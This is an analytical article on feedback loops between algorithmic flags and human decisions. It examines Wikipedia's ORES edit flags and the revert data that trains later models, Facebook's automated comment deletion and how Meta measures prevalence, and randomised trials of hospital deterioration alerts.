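*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) used these thresholds for a regression discontinuity study, comparing edits that scored just below each one with those just above. (Halfaker also helped to build ORES.) The study covered 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020 and included only edits within 0.03 of a threshold. About 14 million edits fell near the yellow threshold, 2.3 million near the orange and 395,000 near the red, and the researchers analysed a weighted sample. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

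| Threshold | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging (yellow) | 6% | 17% |
| Likely damaging (orange) | 25% | 47% |
| Very likely damaging (red) | 73% | 80% |

The percentages are estimates for English Wikipedia, but the researchers used all 23 editions to estimate the size of each jump.

Edits just above and just below a threshold are almost equally likely to be damaging, but patrollers see a dot beside the higher-scoring edit and a milder dot or none beside the other. Patrollers with limited time will open the marked edits first and may never reach the rest. The dot may also make them judge an edit more harshly. The study measured reverts but not how many people looked at each edit, so it can't separate these two explanations. The red dot probably has less effect because edits just below its threshold already have an orange dot, and patrollers revert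 most of them anyway.

In some editions, programs also revert edits automatically at the red threshold, so the jump there may not be entirely due to people. The method also doesn't show how many more reverts the filters caused across Wikipedia. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to estimate this by comparing revert rates before and after ORES was introduced, but the rates varied too much over time.

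They question whether moderation tools should use thresholds at all, since whose work gets checked then depends on an arbitrary number. Huggle, another patrolling tool, ranks edits by estimated risk instead of using a fixed cutoff.

### Who gained from the flags

Before machine-made flags, patrollers relied on cues such as whether an editor had an account. TeBlunthuis and colleagues wanted to know whether the flags would make patrollers rely less on these cues. They also looked at user pages, the profile pages that most committed editors create early on. A missing page suggests that a registered editor is new.

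| Threshold | Editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors narrowed from about nine percentage points to five at the yellow threshold, and from 18 points to six at the orange threshold. This happened because patrollers caught many more edits by registered editors, whom they had previously tended to trust. Reverts of unregistered editors also increased, but by less.

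User pages gave the opposite result. At the yellow threshold, the gap between editors without a page and editors with one grew from under two points to almost 11. The researchers suggest that patrollers may not have been especially suspicious of people without user pages to begin with, so the flags had little unfairness to remove. Alternatively, a flag may replace some cues and reinforce others. A patroller who sees a yellow dot beside an experienced editor's name may assume the software is wrong, and may not do the same for a stranger.

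The researchers found no clear difference by user page at the orange or red threshold, but the estimate at red is very imprecise because only 687 of the 394,000 edits near that threshold came from registered editors with a page. The red flag had a slightly larger effect for unregistered editors than for registered ones, the reverse of the pattern at yellow and orange.

Nobody assigned accounts or user pages at random, so the groups may differ in ways the score doesn't capture. The evidence that the flags caused more reverts is therefore stronger than any explanation of why the groups responded differently.

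### Reverts that other editors undid

To check whether the additional reverts were deserved, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the share of reverts that were "controversial", meaning that a third editor later undid them. Among reverts of unregistered editors' work, this share fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red. They found no clear change for unregistered editors at the yellow threshold, or for editors without user pages at any threshold.

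They interpret the fall as evidence that flags reduce mistaken reverts. But only the share of reverts that were controversial fell, and the number of controversial reverts rose. Patrollers reverted 335 of every 1,000 unregistered edits just below the orange threshold, and about 10 of those reverts were controversial. Just above the threshold, they reverted 502 of every 1,000, and about 14 of those reverts were controversial. An unregistered editor's work was therefore more likely to end up in a dispute if it was flagged.

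The extra reverts still look fairly sound. The 167 extra reverts came with about four extra disputes, a rate of 2.3%, below the usual 3.1%. If third editors are good judges, most of the extra reverts removed real damage, and patrollers were missing similar damage just below the threshold.

That assumption is doubtful, because someone has to notice a bad revert before undoing it, and few people may be watching an obscure article. Third editors may also see the coloured dot and defer to it. The change is also small. For English Wikipedia at the orange threshold, the estimates ranged from a fall of 0.55 percentage points to a rise of 0.27 points.

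### When reverts become training data

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 edits are damaging both just below and just above the yellow threshold, and that patrollers never revert a good edit. At the rates in the study, they would revert about 57 of every 1,000 edits just below the threshold and 172 just above. An engineer who used reverts as labels would record about three times as much damage above the threshold, although the true amount was the same, and would count the damaging edits that nobody reverted as good. A model trained on those labels would tend to give high scores to the kinds of edit that ORES already flagged.

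ORES mostly avoided this problem because volunteers labelled edits for it by hand. They used a tool called Wiki Labels, which hid who had made each edit, and recorded whether the edit was damaging and whether its author had meant well. The training data also included edits by established editors that the builders assumed were fine. That assumption could teach the model to overlook damage by experienced editors, but the assumption didn't depend on what ORES had flagged.

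The newer "revert-risk" models do learn from reverts. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, trained theirs on 8.6 million edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022, each labeled by whether someone had reverted it. ORES was the main tool for finding damage at the time, so its flags very probably influenced some of those labels, though nobody has measured how many.

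Some labels may have come from ORES scores without any human judgement. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer wrote a program called PatruBOT that reverted every new edit above a certain ORES score. An administrator blocked it after editors checked its work together and agreed that it made too many mistakes. Its replacement, SeroBOT, uses a higher threshold. Trokhymovych and colleagues removed edits made by bots, but they don't describe removing human edits that a bot had reverted. They filtered out some "edit wars", in which people repeatedly undo each other's work, but that would not catch an ordinary revert prompted by a flag.

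Some evidence suggests that the distortion is modest. ORES covered only 28 of the 47 languages. In the other 19, the new model gave a randomly chosen reverted edit a higher score than a randomly chosen surviving one 87% of the time, compared with 88% in the languages ORES covered. A model that mainly imitated ORES should have done noticeably worse where ORES had never influenced the reverts. The test is rough, because a single model learned from all the languages at once.

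Using reverts to define bad edits also affects the fairness check. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that ORES flagged unregistered editors' work at 20 times the rate for registered editors, while their best-performing model did so at 9.5 times. They judged their model fairer because its ratio was closer to the 7.9 found in actual reverts. But TeBlunthuis and colleagues had found that, just below the yellow threshold, patrollers reverted unregistered editors about three times as often as registered ones with similar scores. ORES tends to overestimate the risk from unregistered editors, so their edits were probably less damaging than those scores implied. Part of the 7.9 ratio may therefore reflect patrollers' suspicion of unregistered editors rather than the quality of their edits.

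### Whether the loop is complete

This influence runs one way, from an old model's flags to a new model's labels. It becomes a feedback loop if the new model's flags change which edits get reverted and engineers then retrain that model on those reverts.

The new flags are spreading to more Wikipedia editions. In late 2025 engineers calculated thresholds for more than 200 editions that lacked ORES damage models, according to *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. They set each threshold to flag about 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted. On German Wikipedia, that would have flagged about 595,000 edits over roughly a year, of which patrollers had reverted 108,000. The engineers counted the other 487,000 as false alarms, although some may have been damage that nobody noticed. They planned to switch the flags on in small batches, so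 the list of thresholds doesn't show how many editions now use them. The older system hasn't disappeared, since a February 2026 fault report on Phabricator concerns ORES filtering on Recent Changes.

Retraining is less certain. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Retrain revert risk models on a regular basis* (2023) contains a proposal to use moderators' reports of wrong flags, but the machine-learning team postponed a decision. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide a recommendation on the optimal retraining frequency for ML models* (2025), Wikimedia's researchers recommended retraining at least once a year. They had tested models trained on different years against English Wikipedia edits from May 2025, and found that precision dropped by about 1% for each year of age. They measured precision against reverts, so a newer model might do better because vandalism had changed or because it had learned patrollers'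 current habits, including their response to flags.

Annual retraining on reverts would create the full loop, but there is no public evidence that the loop has occurred. The most direct version would involve Automoderator, which, according to Wikimedia Design, uses revert-risk scores to revert edits automatically. If those reverts entered the training data, the model would be trained on the results of its own scores. Engineers could prevent this by leaving out every edit that a program had reverted.

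Removing the influence of flags on human patrollers is harder. The most reliable way is to have people label a random sample of edits without seeing the score or the author. Halfaker and Geiger needed tens of thousands of labels for some models, whereas collecting reverts takes no extra work. A compromise would be to keep training on reverts and test the resulting models on a few thousand hand-labelled edits.

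### What a revert does to a newcomer

Flags can also change the data by changing who keeps editing. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, which found that editors did better work after a revert. They also cite research showing that newcomers are less likely to keep editing after a revert, especially if nobody clearly explains what they did wrong. Both findings can be true, because only editors who come back can improve. A 2013 paper by Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues linked Wikipedia's quality control, including its software, to a decline in active editors.

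This matters most at the yellow threshold, where well-meaning newcomers make many of the flagged edits. For registered editors without a user page, the yellow flag added about 12 reverts per 100 edits. Some of those reverts may not have driven anyone away. A simple comparison of reverted newcomers with others could exaggerate the harm, because careless newcomers may get more reverts and also lose interest sooner.

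A better test would compare how many newcomers were still editing a month after a first edit that scored just above or just below the yellow threshold. Suppose the flag raised their chance of a revert by 12.5 percentage points and lowered their chance of staying by two. If the flag affected them only through the revert, each extra revert would have cut the chance of staying by 16 points (2 ÷ 0.125). TeBlunthuis and colleagues did not measure this, though they recommend tracking reverts of sensitive groups.

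Departures could also feed back into the models. A newcomer who leaves after one reverted edit adds one bad example to the training data and none of the good edits that might have followed, which makes new accounts look riskier. If newcomers stay and improve, new accounts look less risky.

Patrollers can reduce the harm and still use the flags. ORES has a separate model that estimates whether an edit was made in good faith, and Recent Changes lets patrollers combine its estimates with the damage filter. They can then find editors who made honest mistakes and explain the rules to them. PatruBOT, by contrast, gave so little explanation that confused editors wrote to the ORES team to ask why the software rated their edits poorly.

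## Automated removal of comments on Facebook

TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how flagging a Wikipedia edit affected what happened to it, but they didn't follow the editor afterwards. Researchers have tracked what Facebook users wrote in the weeks after software deleted one of their comments.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs models that estimate how likely a comment is to break a particular rule. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate system then decides whether to delete the comment, make it less visible or send it to a human reviewer. A comment with a low score stays up. Reviewers work through a queue ranked by how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules (Meta, 2024). When the software deletes a comment automatically, no moderator sees it first, so the score can't sway a moderator's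 judgement in the way that Wikipedia's coloured dots may.

Meta trains its models on reviewers' decisions, and its *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) calls this a "human-technology feedback loop". Reviewers used to spend most of their time on content that users had reported. Software now ranks the queue, so it has more influence over which comments get a human label. Comments that score low and that nobody reports get no human label, so the training data have selective labels.

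### What people wrote after a deletion

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied the model that enforces Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. (Cheng worked at Meta.) The model scored each comment from 0 to 1. If the score was above a lower threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't changed their settings to show all comments. If it was above a higher threshold, Facebook immediately deleted the comment and sent its author a warning. Authors who had broken the rules once recently also couldn't post for a day. Other users saw no sign of the deletion.

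The data covered 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used regression discontinuity on the first comment in each thread, or by each author, that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. Their main estimates of the effects of deletion used about 191,000 short threads and 162,000 first-time offenders. Comments below a threshold could still be deleted if users reported them, and other systems could prevent the deletion of comments above it, so the researchers divided the jump in each outcome at the threshold by the change in the share of comments deleted.

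| Whose comments, and for how long | Change in later comments | Change in later comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a short thread | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Everyone except the author, short thread | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
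| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −9.8 (−42.0 to 22.3) | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. A short thread is one with 20 or fewer comments before the comment in question.

These effects are large. Short threads just below the deletion threshold later received about 28 further comments, of which Facebook hid or deleted 1.5 on average. First-time offenders just below the threshold made 13 posts or comments in the following week, of which Facebook hid or deleted 0.23. Deletion therefore cut their activity by about a third and their recorded violations by about half. Much of the drop in violations came from the drop in activity, since people who comment less also break fewer rules. Per post or comment, recorded violations fell by roughly a quarter.

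Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the drop in commenting wore off while the drop in rule-breaking lasted. The second conclusion needs care because each figure is a total since the deletion. If deletion had kept preventing 0.12 violations a week, the total after four weeks would have been nearly 0.5, but the estimate is 0.19. Most of the reduction came early, and commenters did not make up for it by breaking more rules later. The study followed people for at most 28 days.

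Deletion had no clear effect in threads that already had more than 20 comments, possibly because participants in a long thread are less likely to see any one comment. But there were only about 50,000 such threads, and the estimate ranged from three fewer violations to almost eight more, so deletion could still have helped as much as it did in short threads.

The reduction among other people in short threads is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that deleting a comment stops the conversation from derailing, but Facebook would normally have hidden a comment just below the deletion threshold, so few people would have seen it either way. Perhaps commenters who got a warning left the conversation, and the others had nobody to argue with. The study excluded the commenter's own comments from this count but included other people's replies to them.

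### Hiding comments

Hiding a comment had almost no effect on what anyone wrote later. For first-time offenders, the estimated effect was 0.007 more violations over a week, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 0.011. Hidden comments scored lower than deleted ones, so the results for hiding and deletion concern different kinds of comment.

Another difference between deleting and hiding comments is that Facebook told authors only about deletions, as Grüning and Katsaros (2026) point out in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*. The warning may have caused most of deletion's effect. The Facebook data can't confirm this, because deletion and warning always came together.

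Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the second, which began in November 2023, software hid offensive posts and comments from half the users. Those users viewed offensive posts 95% less often, but over 60 days the researchers found no change in how much offensive content they wrote. This is limited evidence about how people respond to having their own posts hidden, because the trial randomly assigned the filter to readers, and an author's posts stayed visible to everyone in the other group. It tested whether people write less abuse when they see less of it. Each group of 50,000 also wrote only about 100 offensive comments, too few to detect a change of, say, a fifth.

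Facebook has since changed its penalties. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023) announced that the company would put more effort into explaining removals and be slower to block people from posting. If the warning caused the benefit, this change should preserve most of it, but the results for repeat offenders come from the older, stricter system.

### People who change their wording

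Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted a comment. A commenter who stops making threats therefore looks the same in the data as one who rewords them so that the software misses them. The true fall in rule-breaking could be smaller than the recorded fall.

Meta predicts in *How technology detects violations* that people "will keep trying to evade our technology". In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested leading classifiers on tweets that native speakers had labelled, and found that some errors depended on spelling or context. The study shows that wording can defeat a classifier, but not how often people change their wording to evade one.

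People sometimes change what they post when software flags a draft. Grüning and Katsaros summarise an earlier trial, by Katsaros and two colleagues, in which Twitter asked users to reconsider offensive replies before sending them. These users sent fewer of those replies and wrote fewer offensive tweets later. If a user softened a reply, the change could have been an improvement or an evasion, depending on whether the threat or insult was still there.

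Rewording also affects the next version of the classifier. Suppose a group of users would have written 100 threats, and the classifier would have caught them all. After warnings, they write only 50, and reword 20 of those so that the classifier misses them. The platform records only the 30 that the classifier catches, a fall of 70%, although the real fall is 50%. The classifier's recall has dropped to 60%. If engineers retrain it on the 30 recorded threats, it will relearn the old wording.

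User reports could reveal the other 20 if someone reads them. In 2023, Facebook's software also sorted the reports, and people never reviewed some that it rated low-risk (Axios, *Facebook's content-review black hole*, 2023).

### Estimating what the software missed

To find violations that nobody flagged, a platform can have people label the content in a random sample of views. Meta calls the result prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks a rule. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that the figure includes content that the software never detected, that reviewers wrongly left up, or that people saw before its removal.

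The "proactive rate", the share of removed content that software found before anyone reported it, is a more flattering figure. For hate speech on Facebook it rose from 23.6% to over 97%, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). But a platform that missed nearly all hate speech could still have a proactive rate of 97%, because the rate doesn't count content that stays up. Meta itself makes this point and prefers prevalence, but few companies publish that figure. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) lists only Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

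Outsiders can do something similar when they have the data. Tonneau and colleagues collected the 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and had people label a sample of 540,000. About 0.29% were hateful, averaged across eight languages. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, which no one could have learned from Twitter's own removal records.

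The sample also shows why platforms still need reviewers. About half the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of classifier scores, which makes the scores useful for ranking. But if Twitter had deleted that whole group, fewer than one deletion in 20 would have been correct, because hateful tweets are rare.

Because violations are rare, measuring their prevalence also takes many labels. If 0.07% of views go to violating content, a random sample of 100,000 views will include about 70 violations, and the estimate could plausibly fall anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.09%. Pinterest gets a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling content more often when a classifier scores it as risky. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then divides each sampled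 item's count by its chance of selection, to correct for the oversampling. A police force could make the same correction for crimes it discovers in heavily patrolled areas. The classifier's score affects how precise the estimate is, but it doesn't decide what counts as a violation.

Labelling mistakes are a bigger danger. With a labeller who has a given recall and false-alarm rate,

measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − true prevalence)

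If true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller catches 90% of violations but wrongly marks one harmless view in 1,000, measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure.

Sampling could also settle whether deletion led people to break the rules less often or only to change their wording. Meta could label a random sample of later comments, regardless of score, by people whose earlier comments had scored just above or just below the deletion threshold. If deletion had only changed their wording, the two groups would break the rules equally often.

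### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations, and rely more on user reports for lesser ones. It also relaxed its hate speech policies. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before removing content.

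According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million.

Mistakes fell as well. Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might be wrong, leaving aside large spam attacks. It said that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. SMEX, a digital-rights group, objected that the drop came partly from looking for fewer violations. The objection is fair, because a company that goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 with 75 has halved its mistakes without becoming more accurate.

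Precision is the better measure here, and it seems to have improved. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, though it may not cover the same kinds of removal as the later figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision is calculated from a sample of removed content, so it can't show whether Meta now misses more content that it should remove.

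The largest recorded change in prevalence was in violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table combines Meta's 2025 and 2026 reports, including *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people labelling samples |
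| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

On these figures, the share of views tripled in 18 months. In February 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) reported no meaningful effect on prevalence so far. By August, Meta attributed a second-quarter rise in violent content to "changes we made to reduce mistakes". The company had little reason to invent that explanation, so it is the best evidence that weaker enforcement let more violent content through.

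The size of the actual increase is uncertain because the labelling also changed. Better training for labellers had already raised the measured level in 2024, before the new policy, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). By the formula above, five extra false alarms per 10,000 views would raise the figure by 0.05 percentage points, as much as it rose in the first half of 2026.

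Other categories changed less. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, no higher than the 0.08% reported in Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022). Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to large language models, which it had begun using to find content its older systems missed.

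That improvement may be real, but in March 2026 Meta also said that AI tools would help to measure prevalence starting with the next report. If similar models remove content and label the sample, violations that both miss are not counted. Pinterest checks its labelling model against the majority vote of three people.

The change is a poor test of whether enforcement affects behaviour. Meta loosened its rules and its enforcement together, so some comments that counted as violations in 2024 no longer do. The early figures on mistakes cover only the US, whereas prevalence covers all of Facebook and could hide a larger change in the US. Prevalence also combines any effect on behaviour with the direct effect of leaving more comments up, which would be much larger. If the 2022 estimates still held, each deletion that Facebook no longer made would leave one extra comment up and lead to about 0.2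 further violations by a first-time offender over the next four weeks.

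## Hospital alerts for deteriorating patients

A hospital alert warns staff that a patient may soon need intensive care or die, so that they can step in. The alert is useful only if it changes what happens next, whereas deleting a Facebook comment achieves its main purpose even if it doesn't affect what its author writes later. When staff save a patient, the alert can look like a false alarm because the predicted outcome didn't happen.

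### From vital signs to an alert

The simplest systems add up points. Hospitals across England use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which relies on expert opinion about which measurements matter. It gives up to three points each for breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026, *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*). A total of seven or higher calls for an emergency response. A patient can reach that total without scoring the maximum on any single reading. For example, a fully alert patient scores eight with a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute (2 points), 95% oxygen saturation (1), a systolic blood pressure of 98 (2), a pulse of 115 (2) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1).

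A fitted model instead learns from past patients how much weight each measurement deserves. Joshi and colleagues built one for a hospital in Wigan, in north-west England, from 32,787 hospital stays. It estimates the risk at time t as

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline risk, each x is a measurement and each β is the weight that the model learned for it. The inputs include blood tests and frailty, as well as the highest value, lowest value and trend of each vital sign over the past 12 hours. The trend helps with patients whose breathing is always fast. They set off NEWS2 again and again, but a model that looks at the trend can take into account that nothing has changed.

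At its red threshold, the Wigan model had a precision of 60%, compared with 16% for NEWS2 at seven points. This comparison favors the model because the researchers set the red threshold high to limit false alarms. At a lower threshold, the model performed about as well as NEWS2. The test also used past records from a period when staff were already using NEWS2. When staff responded to a high NEWS2 score, the study counted a false alarm if the patient recovered on the ward and a success if staff moved the patient to intensive care. Nobody had acted on the new model's alerts, so its figures were not distorted in the same ways.

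CONCERN, an American system, uses machine learning to turn patterns in nurses' record-keeping into a green, yellow or red score every hour. Nurses who are worried about a patient check more often and write more comments, sometimes before the vital signs change. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* gives the example of a measurement taken at two in the morning, whose timing is informative whatever the result. If a red score prompts nurses to check a patient more often, the extra checks may help keep the score red, which could create a small feedback loop.

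The alert may go to the bedside nurse, the doctor or a rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who visit patients on other wards. Whoever responds examines the patient and may order tests, give fluids or antibiotics, or arrange a transfer to intensive care. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of delivering the message. A pop-up requires a response but interrupts other work, while a dashboard interrupts nobody but is easy to miss. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, rapid response nurses monitor a mobile dashboard of patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

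### Alert fatigue

Staff who get too many false alarms stop responding to them, which is known as alert fatigue. This happened at two Duke hospitals after they introduced pop-up alerts based on NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2. Amusa and colleagues reported 175,357 alerts, or about four for each patient admitted after the system started. Some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. The rate of intensive care transfer or death fell by an estimated 6% at one hospital and 10% at the other, but both reductions could have been due to chance.

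Machine learning alone did not solve the problem. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, also sells a model that predicts sepsis. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an outside evaluation of the model's performance at the University of Michigan's hospital. It flagged 18% of all patients but caught only about a third of those with sepsis, and about one in eight flagged patients had the condition. Events outside the model can also make alert volumes jump. Amusa and colleagues list a study in which sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the pandemic and the hospital temporarily switched the model off.

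Some newer systems interrupt staff much less. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly. Duke's new model refreshes its data every 20 minutes and predicts deterioration over the next 12 hours. Staff checked its output against patient outcomes throughout 2024 before it went live in May 2025, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. A low alert count doesn't prove that a model is better, because raising the alert threshold also reduces the number of alerts.

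### Trials that assigned alerts at random

Good predictions don't guarantee better outcomes, because staff may already know that the patient is ill or may have no effective treatment to offer. Hospitals can test whether alerts help by giving them to some wards and not others, then comparing death rates.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports on SCREEN, a trial of a sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The alert fired when a patient met at least two of three criteria, on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, within 12 hours. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes how 45 wards began with the alert running silently in the background. Every two months another five wards, in random order, switched to visible alerts. This stepped-wedge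 design lets researchers compare wards with and without visible alerts in the same months.

The visible alerts changed what staff did. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% when the alert was silent, according to a detailed summary by Critical Care Reviews. The same summary gives these results for about 60,000 patients:

| Outcome | Silent alerts | Visible alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
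|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Admission to intensive care | 5.1% | 6.0% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| "Code blue" emergency call | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 3.6% | 4.5% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* gut infection | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

The trial's main result is a 15% reduction in deaths, but the raw death rates were almost identical with and without visible alerts. Patients with visible alerts came later in the trial on average, and more of them had COVID-19 on admission (11.8% against 5.2%), so it was reasonable to adjust for the date, as the researchers had planned. But the estimated benefit depends entirely on how well that adjustment removed the effects of the pandemic.

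Antibiotics may explain the rise in *C. difficile* infections, which often follow antibiotic treatment, since more patients got new antibiotics after a visible alert. The rise in dialysis is harder to explain. The trial's estimate implies about 140 extra survivors, against roughly 200 extra patients on dialysis, so even if every patient saved by the alerts went on to need dialysis, they would account for only part of the rise.

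CONCERN has the clearest result for a machine-learning system. Its trial randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a reduction of over 35% in the risk of death. An early version of the trial paper reported an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but a correction published in 2026 implies about 4%.

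More CONCERN patients had unplanned transfers to intensive care, but fewer died. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues from this result against treating every transfer as a failure, because an early transfer may save the patient. The choice of outcome also matters for retraining. When staff respond to a flag by transferring a patient who then survives, the flag will look right if the hospital trains its model to predict transfers, but wrong if it trains the model to predict deaths.

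Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials to find out whether simple rules or fitted models save more lives. Compared with usual care, the odds of death were 9% lower with rules and 22% higher with fitted models, but both estimates were so imprecise that either approach could be considerably better or worse than usual care. No trial had compared the two directly. The results are uncertain partly because the main analysis used strict criteria for combining trials. It left out SCREEN, which counted deaths over a longer period, and CONCERN, which included intensive care units.

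In CoMET, one of the trials in that analysis (published in 2026), an AI risk display was on for some beds and off for others. Staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker to the beds with the display, which undid the randomisation by making the two groups different. Yin and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

A further randomised trial is planned in South Korea. Kim, Kim and colleagues published its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, in October 2026. Like SCREEN, the trial will introduce the alerts in stages.

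### Studies without random assignment

Most reports of lives saved by hospital AI come from weaker study designs. CHARTwatch, a machine-learning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, is one of the better-studied examples. Verma and colleagues compared patients before and after its launch, both in general medicine and in other medical units that didn't have it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports 13,649 admissions in general medicine and 8,470 in the comparison units. Among patients not receiving palliative care, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.6% in general medicine and from 2.1% to 1.9% in the comparison units. So only about 0.3 of the 0.5 percentage point drop in general medicine can be credited to CHARTwatch, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

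COMPOSER had no such comparison group. In its evaluation of 6,217 patients with sepsis, over 705 days before launch and 145 days after, the death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17%. But alerts can also change who counts as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases a month and 11 of those patients die. If alerts lead staff to recognise 20 additional, milder cases, and all of those patients survive, the death rate falls from 11% to 9.2% even though no lives were saved. There is no evidence that this happened in San Diego, and treatment there did follow sepsis guidelines more closely after the launch. Still, counting deaths among all patients, as SCREEN did, avoids the problem.

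A larger before-and-after study, published in July 2026, followed 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey, where Epic's Deterioration Index sends alerts to rapid response teams. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026). Those figures imply a 24% drop in the odds of death, but the drop was 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. Some of the improvement thus came from a change in who the patients were, and the adjustment may have missed other changes.

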